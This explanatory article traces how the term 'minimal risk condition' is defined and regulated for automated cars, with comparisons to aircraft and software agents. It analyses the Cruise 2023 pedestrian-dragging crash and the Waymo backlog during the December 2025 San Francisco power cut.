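# Minimal risk conditions in aircraft, automated cars and software agents

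## What is a minimal risk condition?

A minimal risk condition (MRC) is the state an automated vehicle puts itself in when it cannot or should not finish its trip. For a car, this means being stopped on the shoulder, or in its lane if it cannot reach the shoulder. The term is used in engineering standards for automated cars, but any machine that runs without constant human attention needs a fallback for when a part breaks or it meets conditions it cannot handle. Aircraft need one, and so do software agents, which are AI models that pursue a task over many steps by calling tools that change files, accounts or other systems.

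Suppose a driverless shuttle, an airliner and a software agent each lose a main sensor. The shuttle is moving slowly through a town when it loses its forward lidar, the laser scanner that measures the distance to whatever lies ahead. It can brake to a halt within a few metres, and it needs no lidar to stay there. An airliner that loses its airspeed readings at cruising height cannot stop in the air, because its wings hold it up only while it is moving. Its crew must fly on with the remaining instruments until they reach a runway. A software agent's nearest equivalent to a sensor is the tool it uses to check the state of whatever it is working on. If the agent is halfway through a batch of payments and the tool that shows the account balance begins to return errors, it can stop at once by making no further calls. But stopping does not reverse the payments it has already sent, and it leaves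 the remaining suppliers unpaid.

### Levels, triggers and manoeuvres

Most of the vocabulary comes from J3016, a recommended practice in which SAE International, an engineering standards body, sorts driving automation into levels from 0 to 5. An automated driving system (ADS) is the hardware and software that does the whole task of driving while it is on. SAE uses the term only for level 3 and above. At level 2, a car may steer and brake for long stretches, but its driver has to keep watching the road. Regulators make the same distinction. In a text on driver assistance on EUR-Lex, the European Union's database of law, they let the driver disengage from driving only when an ADS is on.

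The makers of a level 3 or level 4 system design it for particular roads, weather, speeds and times of day, which together form its operational design domain (ODD). When the car leaves its ODD, or something it needs for driving fails, normal operation must give way to a fallback, which is whatever the system or its operator does from then on. The minimal risk manoeuvre is the driving that takes the car from the trigger to the MRC. A fallback's end state is the state in which it finishes, such as a parked car, a landed aircraft or a halted program.

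Levels 3 and 4 differ in who has to do this work. At level 3 the ADS prompts a human to take over, and SAE expects the human to reach the MRC if the trip cannot continue. At level 4 the ADS must reach it without relying on a human to stand ready. National rules can narrow this difference. China's mandatory standard GB 44721:2026, for example, requires a level 3 system to carry out the manoeuvre too if the human fails to respond. The standard came out on 30 July 2026, according to GlobalAutoRegs, a website that tracks vehicle regulations.

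SAE's two triggers, a failure and an exit from the ODD, do not cover every emergency. *Teleoperation Operational Design Domain based on Minimal Risk Maneuver Capability* (Brettin, Salem et al., 2026) describes an automated car that reaches a construction site it cannot handle and calls a remote operator to guide it through. If the radio link drops halfway, the car is already outside its ODD, so the exit trigger does not apply. SAE puts the lost link under a separate heading, "failure mitigation strategy", with stopping in the lane as an example, and treats such strategies as outside the scope of J3016. A car can therefore stop in an emergency without reaching an MRC in SAE's sense.

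### From "minimised" to "mitigated"

The current text of J3016, as quoted by Brettin and colleagues, defines an MRC as a "stable, stopped condition" that a user or an ADS may reach through the fallback "to reduce the risk of a crash" when the trip "cannot or should not be continued". SAE's earlier wording was looser. The version in the Automated Driving Behaviors Consortium's *Minimal Risk Condition Behaviors* (2019) has only "a condition" and does not mention stability or stopping.

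The British standards body BSI changed its definition in a similar way. Its vocabulary entry *Minimal risk condition* (2023) is in its fifth version and includes the previous four. In January 2020, BSI defined an MRC as a state in which "the likelihood of a collision is minimised". By June 2020, it had replaced this with a "stable, stopped condition" meant to reduce the risk of a crash. The March 2022 version widened "crash" to "a collision or other loss". The April 2023 version specified the minimal risk manoeuvre as the way to reach an MRC and added remotely operated vehicles.

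The June 2020 revision matters most. It made a standstill the only acceptable end state, and it weakened the claim about risk from minimising the likelihood of a collision to reducing the risk. A state minimises that likelihood only if no other state within reach has a lower one, which an ADS with a broken sensor would struggle to establish. Showing that a stop reduces the risk only requires comparing it with driving on. The name kept the word "minimal" even though the definition no longer required the risk to be minimal. FAME's *Minimal risk condition (MRC)* (2023), part of an EU-funded taxonomy, likewise defines a minimal risk condition as a stopped state that "reduces" the risk of a crash.

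The United Nations has since changed the name as well. UN News' *New global rules clear the road for driverless vehicles* (2026) reported that the UN's forum for vehicle regulations adopted the first global rules for automated driving systems in June 2026. In these rules, MRC stands for "mitigated risk condition". Some of the wording was still being changed as late as 12 May 2026, when a proposal listed in GlobalAutoRegs' *ADS* (2026) replaced "minimal risk manoeuvre" with "fallback to a mitigated risk condition" in an annex of the draft UN Regulation. GlobalAutoRegs lists the same change for the sister text, a global technical regulation. Neither entry gives a reason. Plausibly, the drafters wanted a name that implies no more than the definition does, since a mitigated risk may still be considerable. China's standard, published a month after the UN vote, uses "minimum risk condition", so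 three terms are now in use for much the same thing.

The drafters also left the end state fairly open. In GlobalAutoRegs' *ADS guidance and interpretation document*, they expect a vehicle in a mitigated risk condition to be at a full stop with its parking brake on, perhaps with hazard lights flashing. It could stop in its lane, on the shoulder, after exiting the highway or in the nearest parking spot. They cut one explanatory passage because, according to GlobalAutoRegs' summary of the proposal, the expert group had not fully explored how fallbacks would differ between two classes of vehicle.

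### Does a stop in a live lane count?

BSI's examples show how much the right stop depends on the circumstances. A car on a highway with a minor sensor fault may move to the hard shoulder and slow down gently, while a low-speed urban shuttle with a damaged forward lidar might halt on the spot. The hard case falls between these two, when a car in fast traffic halts in its lane because it can do nothing better.

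The legal scholar Bryant Walker Smith discussed this case in a 2022 essay for the Stanford Center for Internet and Society and proposed splitting the term in two. The *attainable* MRC is the best state the car can reach given everything that limits it, including faults in its ADS. The *expected* MRC is the state it ought to reach given only the limits of the road and of the vehicle apart from the ADS.

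Three of Smith's cases show the difference between an attainable MRC and an expected one. If a driveshaft breaks in heavy traffic, it may be physically impossible to reach the shoulder, so a stop in the lane is both attainable and expected. The same holds if a blizzard suddenly makes a narrow road impassable. In the third case, the car hits a deer, loses critical sensors and can no longer tell whether the way to the shoulder is clear. Stopping in the lane may still be the best it can do. But the road is open and the car can still drive, so the expected MRC is on the shoulder, and the ADS has failed to reach it. Smith adds that such a failure does not necessarily mean the design is bad, but he still wants people to count it as a failure.

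Smith's main argument for the split is that level 3 would disappear if an MRC were whatever state a given ADS can manage under the circumstances. Every ADS that stops at all would then achieve an MRC, and so would pass SAE's test for level 4, which is that the system reliably achieves one. Yet the textbook example of level 3 has long been a car that stops when its driver ignores the request to take over, but does not consistently reach the shoulder. Under Smith's proposal, the expected MRC is the same at both levels, and they differ in whether the human or the ADS has to achieve it.

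He concedes that the weak point is the line between the ADS and the rest of the car. It is unclear whether a brake actuator belongs to the ADS, and the question may have no good answer in a vehicle designed for automation from the start. This makes it hard to classify particular breakdowns. It is less of a problem for the argument about levels, because SAE already relies on the same line to separate failure mitigation by the vehicle from fallback by the ADS.

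### Why an MRC need not be a safe state

*A Taxonomy to Unify Fault Tolerance Regimes for Automotive Systems* (Stolte, Ackermann and colleagues, 2022) starts from the standard engineering definition of safety, the absence of unreasonable risk. Risk combines the probability of harm with its severity. A safe state is any state in which the system's risk stays below the threshold people accept.

Unlike a safe state, an MRC is defined by how the vehicle reached it. The vehicle is in an MRC because its safety mechanism took it there, even if the risk is still above the threshold for a safe state. A car stopped in the dark just beyond a blind bend may well be above that threshold. A vehicle can also be in a safe state without being in an MRC, as is a car with no faults driving in ordinary traffic.

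The standards differ on this. Stolte and colleagues report that the draft of the international standard ISO 21448 equates the two, while the technical report ISO/TR 4804 keeps them apart. They side with ISO/TR 4804, and Brettin and colleagues follow them, adding that what counts as "safe" can depend on the audience and on society. In their view, a vehicle that simply stops without analysing its surroundings has not carried out a minimal risk manoeuvre, even if it happens to end in an MRC.

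The distinction matters for reporting. In April 2026 SAE commented on the list of failures that manufacturers must report under the draft UN rules. The list included failure to achieve an MRC. But according to GlobalAutoRegs' summary of SAE's note, the draft did not require a report when a vehicle achieved its MRC in an "unsafe stop location", and did not define that phrase.

### Fail-safe and fail-operational

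A fail-safe device responds to a failure by going to a safe state, usually by switching off. For example, a gas hob with a flame sensor closes its valve when the flame goes out. A fail-operational device keeps working after a failure, as a laptop with a charged battery does when the mains power fails.

Engineers use both terms loosely, and some call a system "fail-operational" if it keeps only its core functions running until it can stop. Stolte and colleagues propose a stricter scheme that assigns a value *o(f)* to each combination of faults *f*. The value is 1 if the system still does its job in a safe state, 0 if it has stopped doing its job but is in a safe state, and −1 otherwise. When *o(f)* is 1, they compare the system's remaining performance with its nominal performance, which is the performance they expect of a fault-free system.

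| Regime | *o(f)* | Performance | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fail-operational | 1 | At least nominal | Laptop on battery after a power cut |
| Fail-degraded | 1 | Below nominal | Engine in "limp home" mode, which allows the trip to go on at reduced speed |
| Fail-safe | 0 | Function ceases | Gas hob that closes its valve |
| Fail-unsafe | −1 | Not relevant | Gas hob that keeps the gas flowing |

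Under this scheme, a car that pulls over and stops is fail-safe only if being stopped there is a safe state. If it stops somewhere too dangerous, it is fail-unsafe even though it has reached an MRC.

The label also depends on which part of the machine it describes. Stolte and colleagues give the example of a steering system with two electric motors. A motor that develops a fault stops applying torque, so the motor is fail-safe. If the second motor can supply all the torque that the steering nominally needs, the steering as a whole is fail-operational. If it can supply only part of that, but enough to steer safely, the steering is fail-degraded. A component can therefore stop safely because something else keeps working, which matters especially in an aircraft, which has to keep flying. Each label also holds for a particular combination of faults. To call a whole system fail-operational, its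 engineers would have to know every combination that can occur, which Stolte and colleagues call "challenging to say the least".

### "Fail-safe defaults" in computer security

Software engineers know the word "fail-safe" from another source, the eight design principles for protecting information in computers that the computer scientists Jerome Saltzer and Michael Schroeder published in 1975. One of these, "fail-safe defaults", gives a program or user no access to anything unless someone has explicitly granted it. Cryptosmith's *Security Design Principles* illustrates this with a shop's emergency exit: outsiders cannot come in through it, and people inside may use it only in an emergency.

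Saltzer and Schroeder reason that somebody designing a large system will forget a case. If the system refuses access unless there is permission, it will refuse access in the forgotten case, and a user who cannot open a file soon complains. If the system instead allows access unless there is a prohibition, it will grant access that it should have refused, and nobody may notice in normal use.

Before a program acts, this default settles what it is allowed to do. For an MRC, the default that matters is what a system does on its own when it detects trouble in the middle of a task and receives no instruction. A software agent may hold only the permissions its operator granted and still have no sensible way to break off a half-finished batch of payments. Saltzer and Schroeder described a version of this problem, in which a file's owner withdraws a user's access while the user is working on the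 file. They wrote that letting the user finish may be unacceptable, but that cutting off access at once may severely disrupt the work.

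## How does an automated car bring itself to a stop?

An automated car's stop begins with a trigger and ends when the car may drive again. In between, the automated driving system (ADS) may ask a human to take over, then chooses where to stop, brakes, and secures the car at a standstill. The most general description of this sequence is *Intelligent transport systems* (2024), a voluntary standard from the International Organization for Standardization (ISO 23793-1). It covers light vehicles with an ADS at levels 3 to 5. The EU, Germany, China and the UN have their own rules, which differ in how strict they are about where the car stops.

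### What sets off the manoeuvre

SAE's two triggers are a failure and an exit from the ODD. For level 3, ISO adds a third, a human who does not take over when asked. The ADS stops the car as a last resort, when it can no longer go on driving. A car that waits out a downpour for a few minutes while still within its ODD has only paused. The ADS can drive on after a pause, but it cannot return to normal operation automatically once a minimal risk manoeuvre has begun.

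The ISO standard does not cover how an automated driving system should detect a failure or decide to start the manoeuvre. ISO's explanation is that there are many possible cases and the industry has not agreed on how to classify them. Two cars that meet the standard may therefore react differently to the same fault.

*Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2022/1426* (2022) is more specific. It applies to fully automated vehicles, such as shuttles in a set area, lorries on a fixed route between two hubs and cars that park themselves. Their ADS must diagnose its own faults and work out whether it can still do the whole driving task. If a fault does not significantly compromise its performance, the ADS only has to respond safely. It must carry out a minimal risk manoeuvre if a failure prevents it from driving or if it reaches the edge of its ODD, and it must aim to do so after an accident.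 Passengers must also have a way to request the manoeuvre.

In March 2026 the European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/481* added detailed rules for automated valet parking, in which a car drives itself between a drop-off point and a parking space at no more than 30 km/h. It left the general rules on the manoeuvre unchanged. Under the new rules, a car that only appears to have left its ODD, for instance because of a brief positioning error, may continue as soon as it confirms that it is still inside. If the system recognises misuse or damage, the car must go directly to an MRC.

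### Asking a human first

A level 3 system usually asks the driver to take over before it stops. UN Regulation No. 157 covers automated lane-keeping systems, which are level 3 systems for motorways and similar roads. If the driver does not respond, the system may start the stopping manoeuvre no earlier than 10 seconds after the request began, unless the system or the vehicle has a severe failure, in which case it may start at once. At 130 km/h, the highest speed the regulation allows, a car travels 361 metres in 10 seconds. The system therefore needs enough working equipment to keep driving safely while it waits, and then to stop if nobody takes over.

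ISO describes two ways of stopping the car that overlap when the driver does not respond. It lists the driver's failure to take over as a trigger for the minimal risk manoeuvre, which the ADS carries out. It also adopts SAE's definition of a failure mitigation strategy, in which the vehicle rather than the ADS brings itself to a controlled stop, and that definition includes a driver's "prolonged failure" to perform the fallback. A roadside observer could not tell which of the two had stopped the car.

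The UN's new rules, UN Regulation No. 185 and Global Technical Regulation (GTR) No. 26, also leave the handover unsettled. They distinguish automated driving features that rely on a "fallback user" from features that do not. In September 2026 Canada, Finland, the Netherlands, Norway and the European Transport Safety Council proposed changes, which GlobalAutoRegs summarises. One would make a feature with a fallback user go straight to an MRC when there is too little time for a safe handover, so that an unprepared person does not suddenly have to drive. Another would make the ADS abandon the handover and stop if the user is still not suitably engaged when the time runs out. The ADS would also have to give up control gradually, and could increase its control again if the vehicle began to respond unsafely.

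The EU regulation on fully automated vehicles leaves out the request to a driver. Some of these vehicles have a driver's seat and a manual mode, but they may switch modes only at a standstill. An on-board or remote operator may ask the automated driving system (ADS) to start the minimal risk manoeuvre but may not drive, and the ADS has to reach the minimal risk condition by itself.

### Three ways to stop

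ISO divides the manoeuvres into stops in a traffic lane and stops on the road shoulder. A traffic-lane stop is either a straight stop (type 1), in which the car brakes without following the lane, or an in-lane stop (type 2), in which it steers to stay between the lane boundaries. A road-shoulder stop (type 3) takes the car out of traffic. The table shows what each type requires of the car.

| Type | Sensors | Steering |
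|---|---|---|
| 1. Straight stop | Detection of obstacles ahead | Enough control to keep the car stable |
| 2. In-lane stop | Obstacles ahead and the position of the lane | Continuous steering along the lane |
| 3. Road-shoulder stop | As for an in-lane stop, plus the shoulder and the traffic beside and behind the car | Steering across the lane boundary, and possibly across several lanes |

A car may be able to stop in its lane without visible lane markings. Under ISO's definition, a lane boundary can also come from the car's position on a digital map, from magnetic markers or from crash barriers. A car whose cameras have failed may therefore still be able to follow its lane if it can determine its position precisely. Reaching the shoulder is harder, because a map cannot show whether another car is coming up alongside or a broken-down lorry is on the shoulder.

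The published standard sets minimum requirements and tests only for the straight stop and the in-lane stop, which it calls the two simplest types. Both leave the car in traffic. For each, the standard covers operating speed, detection, acceleration, lateral control and where the car stops. In August 2024, ISO registered Part 2 of its *Intelligent transport systems* as a new project. Part 2 covers the road-shoulder stop, which takes the car out of traffic.

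The aim is always to stop in the safest way the car can, which is often not the quickest. ISO rules out sudden hard braking as the general method and expects the automated driving system to keep checking for ways to lower the risk as the car slows down. The manoeuvre may break traffic rules if this lowers the risk, and ISO gives the example of stopping in the lane.

Conditions can change during the manoeuvre, so the framework also sets rules for switching from one type of stop to another. Suppose a car is heading for the shoulder when the sensors on that side fail. It can no longer check that its path is clear, but it can still follow its lane, so an in-lane stop is now the sensible choice. If it then loses track of the lane, only a straight stop is left. Switching in the other direction is more demanding. A car that has begun an in-lane stop should head for the shoulder only if it has the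 sensors and steering to do so, and enough speed left to get there.

Smith, the legal scholar who proposed splitting the term MRC in two, had earlier suggested a finer hierarchy of end states. His description for the Stanford Center for Internet and Society includes stopping in place, on a narrow shoulder, on a wide shoulder, in a car park and in front of a hospital's emergency department. The hospital example shows that the best place to stop can depend on the passengers as well as the traffic. *Minimal Risk Condition for Safety Assurance of Automated Driving Systems* also calls for hierarchies of MRCs, because an ADS can degrade in many ways.

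### Braking from motorway speed

UN Regulation No. 157 and the EU regulation both require the ADS to aim for a deceleration of no more than 4 metres per second squared (m/s²), which slows the car by 14.4 km/h every second. Both allow harder braking after a severe failure.

A car that brakes at a constant rate *a* from a speed *v* stops in a time of *v/a* and a distance of *v²/2a*. At 130 km/h (36.1 m/s), a car braking at 4 m/s² therefore needs 36.1/4, or about 9 seconds, and 36.1²/8, or about 163 metres. If it first waits 10 seconds, without slowing, for a driver who never responds, it takes 19 seconds and 524 metres in total.

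| Starting speed | Deceleration | Time | Distance |
|---|---|---|---|
| 130 km/h | 2 m/s² | 18.1 s | 326 m |
| 130 km/h | 4 m/s² | 9.0 s | 163 m |
| 130 km/h | 8 m/s² | 4.5 s | 81 m |
| 50 km/h | 4 m/s² | 3.5 s | 24 m |
| 50 km/h | 2.4 m/s² | 5.8 s | 40 m |

The last row is relevant to shuttles. In ordinary driving, the European Commission limits the acceleration of vehicles with standing or unrestrained passengers to 2.4 m/s², because a standing passenger may fall when a belted one would not. It accepts that an emergency may justify more.

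Gentle braking gives the traffic behind more time to react. Suppose another car is following two seconds behind at 130 km/h, which is a gap of 72 metres. If its driver does not react at all, the cars collide after six seconds when the car in front brakes at 4 m/s², and after just over four seconds when it brakes at 8 m/s². But the faulty car travels further when it brakes gently, and it has to keep sensing and steering until it stops.

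Braking in a straight line is a reasonable fallback at low speed or on a straight road, but a poor one for a fast car on a bend. On a motorway bend with a radius of 1,000 metres, a car that brakes in a straight line from 130 km/h at 4 m/s² stops about 13 metres to the side of the lane's path. That is more than three lane widths, so the car would cross other lanes or leave the road. From 50 km/h on the same bend, the offset would be only about 30 centimetres. If a failure also weakens the brakes or the steering, the distances in the table no longer apply, and the Commission requires the ADS to take the vehicle's remaining performance into account.

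### Holding the car still and letting it go

Once the car has stopped, it has to stay where it is and warn others. Under the UN's draft guidance, the parking brake should be on. ISO calls the function that keeps the car in its MRC "standstill management". Under the EU regulation, the ADS must signal its intention to stop to its passengers and other road users, for example with the hazard lights. In an emergency, automatic doors must unlock when it is safe. The ADS must also record when the manoeuvre started, when the car reached the MRC, the position and the reason, so investigators can check where it stopped.

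The rules differ on how the car gets going again. ISO's example sequence goes from the minimal risk condition (MRC) to a sustained standstill and then to manual driving, although ISO notes that the states may differ between automated driving systems. The European Commission lets a fully automated vehicle leave the MRC once its self-checks, an operator or both have confirmed that the cause of the manoeuvre is gone. Self-checks alone can therefore be enough, which is convenient when a vehicle has stopped for heavy rain that has since passed, but less reassuring when the fault may lie in the software that runs them.

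If the cause remains, the car may still be able to move to a better spot. An operator on board may ask the ADS to drive to a nearby location at no more than 6 km/h, using whatever performance it has left. A remote operator may do the same if it is safe. The manufacturer may also provide a manual mode for use after the manoeuvre. A person may operate this mode from outside the vehicle with a remote control at up to 6 km/h, standing no more than 10 metres away with the vehicle in sight. Moving 100 metres at 6 km/h takes a minute, which may be long enough to matter if the car is in a fast lane.

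### Where the rules let a car stop

UN Regulation No. 157 allows a car to slow to a standstill inside its lane, so it plainly permits a stop in traffic. EU Regulation 2022/1426 requires a full standstill "in the safest possible place", taking into account the surrounding traffic and road infrastructure, but does not mention lanes. It therefore allows a car to stop in a lane if the car cannot reach anywhere safer. The EU regulation's definitions are not quite consistent. They describe the manoeuvre as minimising risk by stopping the vehicle in a "safe condition", but describe the minimal risk condition itself only as a stopped state that reduces the risk of a crash.

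Germany's Road Traffic Act sets a similar standard for vehicles with an autonomous driving function. The vehicle must stop in as safe a place as possible and turn on its hazard lights, with due regard to the traffic, to keep its occupants and everyone else as safe as possible. It may do this on its own or when prompted by its technical supervisor, a person who oversees it from outside. This standard, too, can permit a stop in a lane.

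The UN's new rules are the least specific about the end state. According to GlobalAutoRegs, UN Regulation No. 185 and GTR No. 26 set out when a vehicle must go to a minimal risk condition (MRC), but not how it gets there or what the end state must be. The draft guidance includes a stop in the lane as one example. The rules are also flexible in general. UNECE's *Automated Driving Systems* (2026), a record of discussions at the UN Economic Commission for Europe, reports that the rules rely more on a safety case than on strict pass-or-fail tests. A safety case is the manufacturer's documented argument, with evidence, that its system is safe enough.

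Some of those involved want stricter rules. SAE's *ADS guidance and interpretation* (2026) argues that after an ODD exit, features must aim to stop in a safe location that complies with traffic rules, whether or not they have a fallback user. This would make it harder to justify stopping in a live lane when nothing has broken and the car has only reached the edge of its ODD, which the ADS should have anticipated. In September 2026 Canada proposed requiring the ADS to select an MRC as well as attempt to reach one, according to GlobalAutoRegs, but its list of possible resting positions still included the lane. The same month, the UK submitted a paper of open questions about how to define an MRC and what a vehicle must do after reaching one. The guidance document is due for adoption in March 2027.

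It is less clear where China's GB 44721:2026 lets a car stop. According to UNECE, China's delegate told the UN working group in January 2026 that the national rules build on the draft GTR, with additional and more detailed provisions. China therefore probably allows cars to stop in a lane in at least some circumstances, but the additional provisions could restrict this.

| Rules | Required place | Is a stop in a traffic lane acceptable? |
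|---|---|---|
| UN Regulation No. 157 | The car may slow down inside its lane | Yes |
| EU Regulation 2022/1426 | "Safest possible place" | Yes, if nowhere safer is possible |
| German Road Traffic Act | As safe a place as possible | Yes, if nowhere safer is possible |
| UN Regulation No. 185 and GTR No. 26 | Not specified | Yes, the draft guidance lists it |
| China's GB 44721:2026 | Builds on the draft GTR | Probably, in some circumstances |

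The two new UN texts also take effect in different ways. The UN's vehicle forum adopted both in its session of 22 to 26 June 2026, and UNECE announced the vote on 24 June. Connected Automated Driving's *UNECE adopts first-ever global rules allowing fully autonomous vehicles* predicted that the regulation would enter into force about a month later, which looks too early. The United Nations (2026) formal notice of the regulation is dated 30 July, and countries in the underlying 1958 agreement have six months from notification to object. On that timetable, Regulation No. 185 cannot enter into force before the end of January 2027.

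GTR No. 26 falls under a separate 1998 agreement, whose members include the United States. The *Notice and Request for Comment* (2026) from NHTSA, the US road safety regulator, explains that a vote formally establishes a GTR. Each member is then expected to start its own process for adopting all or part of it, but may conclude that it cannot. The GTR therefore has no single date on which it begins to bind manufacturers.

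### What does "possible" mean?

A rule that requires the safest possible place must specify which limits count. In Smith's example of the car that loses its sensors when it hits a deer, the lane may be the safest place the damaged ADS could reach, but a working ADS could have taken the car to the shoulder. "Possible" could therefore refer to either the attainable or the expected MRC. A working ADS can reach every place a damaged one can, so the expected MRC is never riskier than the attainable one, and any difference in risk is due to the ADS.

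Smith prefers the expected MRC as the standard because otherwise the definition of level 4 would be circular, and any ADS that stops at all would meet it. Writing for the Stanford Center for Internet and Society, he derives a minimum requirement from the expected MRC: the car must stop outside any active traffic lane unless the road, or some part of the vehicle other than the ADS, prevents it. A manufacturer cannot lower this requirement by building a worse system. If the main power supply fails and the ADS has no adequate backup, the expected MRC is still a stop on the shoulder. The missing backup explains why the car did not get there, but it does not change the requirement. Under the attainable standard, leaving out the backup would make the test easier to pass.

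People do not say that a driver who has a heart attack and stops in the lane has fallen short of what was expected. Smith argues that an ADS can be judged more strictly because engineers can design it to cope with losing a sensor, whereas nobody can redesign humans to cope with heart attacks. He still finds the attainable MRC useful for describing what a car will do in a bad situation.

Smith concedes that the line between the automated driving system (ADS) and the rest of the vehicle is hard to draw, but that line determines which failures excuse a stop in the lane. A broken brake actuator may excuse one only if it counts as part of the vehicle rather than the ADS. The EU regulation has the same problem. It requires the ADS to allow for damage to the vehicle's brakes and steering, but does not specify whether damage to the ADS's sensors also changes which place counts as the safest possible.

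A similar circularity could arise in the reporting of failures under the UN rules. In July 2026 the drafters revised the guidance on when a manufacturer must report that an ADS failed to achieve an MRC. According to GlobalAutoRegs, they added cases where the ADS does not go to a safe state as set out in the manufacturer's safety case, and removed the provisions on the choice of stopping place. If a safety case provides for a stop in the lane, a car that stops there has followed the plan, so the new provision would not apply even if the shoulder was close. The authority that assesses the safety case could prevent this by refusing to accept such a plan. The drafters agreed to do further work on stops whose location may have contributed to a later collision.

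## When does stopping a car make things worse?

A car can do harm on its way to a stopping place, or by blocking other people once it has stopped. In October 2023, a robotaxi in San Francisco dragged a woman along the road while driving to a spot its software had selected as safer. In 2025 and 2026, large numbers of robotaxis in San Francisco and Wuhan blocked traffic by stopping at the same time.

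### The Cruise crash of 2 October 2023

Cruise, a robotaxi company owned mostly by General Motors, had permission to run driverless cars in San Francisco. At 9:29 p.m. one of its cars, with nobody on board, was waiting at a red light next to a Nissan with a human driver. When the light changed, both cars headed for a pedestrian crossing on the far side of the junction, where a woman was walking against the signal. She had passed the robotaxi's lane and paused in the Nissan's. The Nissan's driver hit her, throwing her into the robotaxi's path, and fled.

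The engineering consultancy Exponent reconstructed what followed. Its analysis is attached to Cruise's *Informational Filing Concerning Public Release of Quinn Emanuel Investigation Report* (2024). Times are in seconds after the robotaxi's bumper touched the woman.

| Time | Event |
|---|---|
| −2.9 | The Nissan hits the woman at 35 km/h without braking |
| −0.78 | She lands in the robotaxi's lane, 6.5 metres from the point of impact |
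| −0.25 | The robotaxi begins to brake and steer, at 31 km/h |
| 0 | The robotaxi hits her at 30 km/h |
| 0.23 | Its left front wheel runs over her |
| 1.78 | It comes to a stop |
| 1.83 | It sets off again, with the woman underneath |
| 3.8 | A wheel slips because her body is resisting the car's motion |
| 5.8 | The software registers a fault from the mismatched wheel speeds and orders a stop |
| 8.8 | The car comes to rest |

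Between the two stops, the car dragged her about 6 metres at up to 12 km/h.

Exponent doubts that the car could have avoided the first impact, since it would have had to start braking the instant she landed. But the safety engineer Koopman (2024) argues in *Anatomy of a Robotaxi Crash* that the car had been tracking both the woman and the Nissan and should have treated the collision in the next lane as a warning. They agree about the second movement. Exponent writes that an attentive human driver would have noticed an impact and not driven on without investigating.

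### Why did the car set off again?

The car was trying to reach a minimal risk condition (MRC) away from moving traffic. Cruise called this manoeuvre an "outermost lane stop".

Two errors led the Cruise car to pull over after the collision. First, the software misjudged where the car had hit the woman. It chose its response according to the estimated severity of a collision, which depended partly on the point of impact, and a frontal collision would have triggered an emergency stop. But the woman was so close to the bumper that the relevant lidar sensors detected only one raised leg, and the software placed her at the side of the car. It therefore chose the milder response of pulling over. Second, the car was already in the outermost lane, where pulling over was supposed to take it, but the map mislabelled the lane's edge, so the software rejected the spot. If either error had not occurred,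 the car would probably have stayed where it was.

Exponent does not say which of the woman's injuries came from the Nissan, the first impact or the dragging, but the manoeuvre clearly caused some of them. A contractor at the scene found blood and skin on the road two to three car lengths from where the car finally stopped, and photographed a trail of blood along its path. Koopman has no doubt that the manoeuvre made her injuries much worse.

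Exponent found no broken hardware and no software faults that could have contributed. Cruise also had a graded set of fallbacks of the kind some safety researchers recommend. Its five "degraded states" ranged from a minor fault, which let the car finish its shift, to the loss of the whole main driving system, which made it stop quickly in its lane. Cruise ranked these states by how well the car could still drive. In this crash the car could drive normally, but its software had calculated the woman's position incorrectly.

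The degraded states did limit the harm. The slipping wheel triggered one of them, which ended the manoeuvre. According to Koopman, the car might otherwise have dragged her up to 30 metres. The software never recognised that a person was under the car, although her legs were visible to one of the car's cameras throughout.

Cruise commissioned this investigation, supplied the data and blacked out parts of the published text, so Koopman advises readers to assume that the account puts the company in the best possible light. That is a good reason to be cautious about the claim that the first impact was unavoidable, but less of a concern for the findings about the second movement, which count against Cruise.

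### Would waiting have helped?

Cruise's remote assistants in Arizona connected to the car within five seconds of the impact. One later recalled seeing the woman flung onto the bonnet, and another recalled that the car "was already pulling over to the side". The car first stopped 1.78 seconds after the impact, so it would have had to wait only about three more seconds for a human to connect, plus the time that person needed to understand the scene.

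Koopman recommends a short wait like this after any detected collision, even under public pressure to keep roads clear. The car should not move until it is clear where every vulnerable road user is, including anyone who may be underneath it. *Lessons from the Cruise Robotaxi Pedestrian Dragging Mishap* (2024) concludes that waiting for remote confirmation could have avoided the dragging. Emergency crews reached the scene eight minutes after the crash and asked the remote assistants to keep the car where it was.

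Waiting would not have guaranteed the right decision. The same remote centre described the crash to Cruise's incident team as a "minor collision", for reasons that remain unexplained. Still, an assistant who had just watched a woman disappear in front of the car would have been very unlikely to tell it to drive on.

In the months before the crash, Cruise's robotaxis had repeatedly blocked streets and obstructed emergency vehicles. Koopman suggests that the many complaints about this may have led Cruise to design its cars to clear the road at once. This explanation is speculative, but Cruise did have that incentive, and stricter rules on stopping places could strengthen it. Bryant Walker Smith's proposed minimum for stopping places would need an exception for a car with somebody trapped underneath.

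### San Francisco, 20 December 2025

Waiting for a human can also cause problems. On 20 December 2025 a power cut hit nearly a third of San Francisco and turned off traffic lights at major junctions. Waymo, Alphabet's robotaxi company, was running about 1,000 cars in the city, according to Axios' *Power outage shows the robotaxi risk in emergencies* (2025). Many of them stopped, and Fortune (2025) described videos of cars standing in the middle of the street with their hazard lights flashing.

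Waymo's *Autonomously navigating the real world* (2025) gives the company's explanation. Its cars treat a dark traffic light as a four-way stop, where drivers take turns, and they crossed more than 7,000 dark signals that day. But a car sometimes asks a remote assistant to confirm that it is safe to go, a check Waymo introduced out of caution when its fleet was small. The power cut produced so many of these requests at once that a backlog formed, and some cars waited long enough to add to the congestion.

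Such a backlog could immobilise a large part of a fleet. Suppose 1,000 cars each normally need a confirmation once every 100 minutes of driving, and the remote staff can answer 50 requests a minute. Only about 10 requests a minute come in, so hardly any cars wait. Now suppose a power cut means each car needs a confirmation once every 10 minutes of driving. If all the cars kept moving, they would send 100 requests a minute, twice what the staff can handle. The queue grows until half the fleet is waiting and the cars still moving send only 50 requests a minute. Each car then waits about 10 minutes for every 10 minutes of driving. These figures are invented, and the reality was probably messier, because a waiting car can also hold up the cars behind it.

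Smith, in *On Waymo's Traffic Jams*, noticed that some robotaxis were blocking others. To clear a jam, the remote staff may need to release particular cars first, which is difficult if the system treats each car as an independent case. Before Waymo published its account, Smith had offered several possible explanations: the staff had lost contact with the cars, the cars had rejected the staff's recommendations, or the company had managed its queue of requests badly. Waymo's account supports the idea of an overloaded queue but does not mention a loss of contact, although Axios reported that the power cut also knocked out cellular networks.

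A car that is waiting for an answer may only have paused, rather than performed a minimal risk manoeuvre, but it can block a fire engine behind it either way. By Smith's argument about levels, though, a car that pauses in an active lane in a way that a human driver would not is arguably level 3 rather than level 4.

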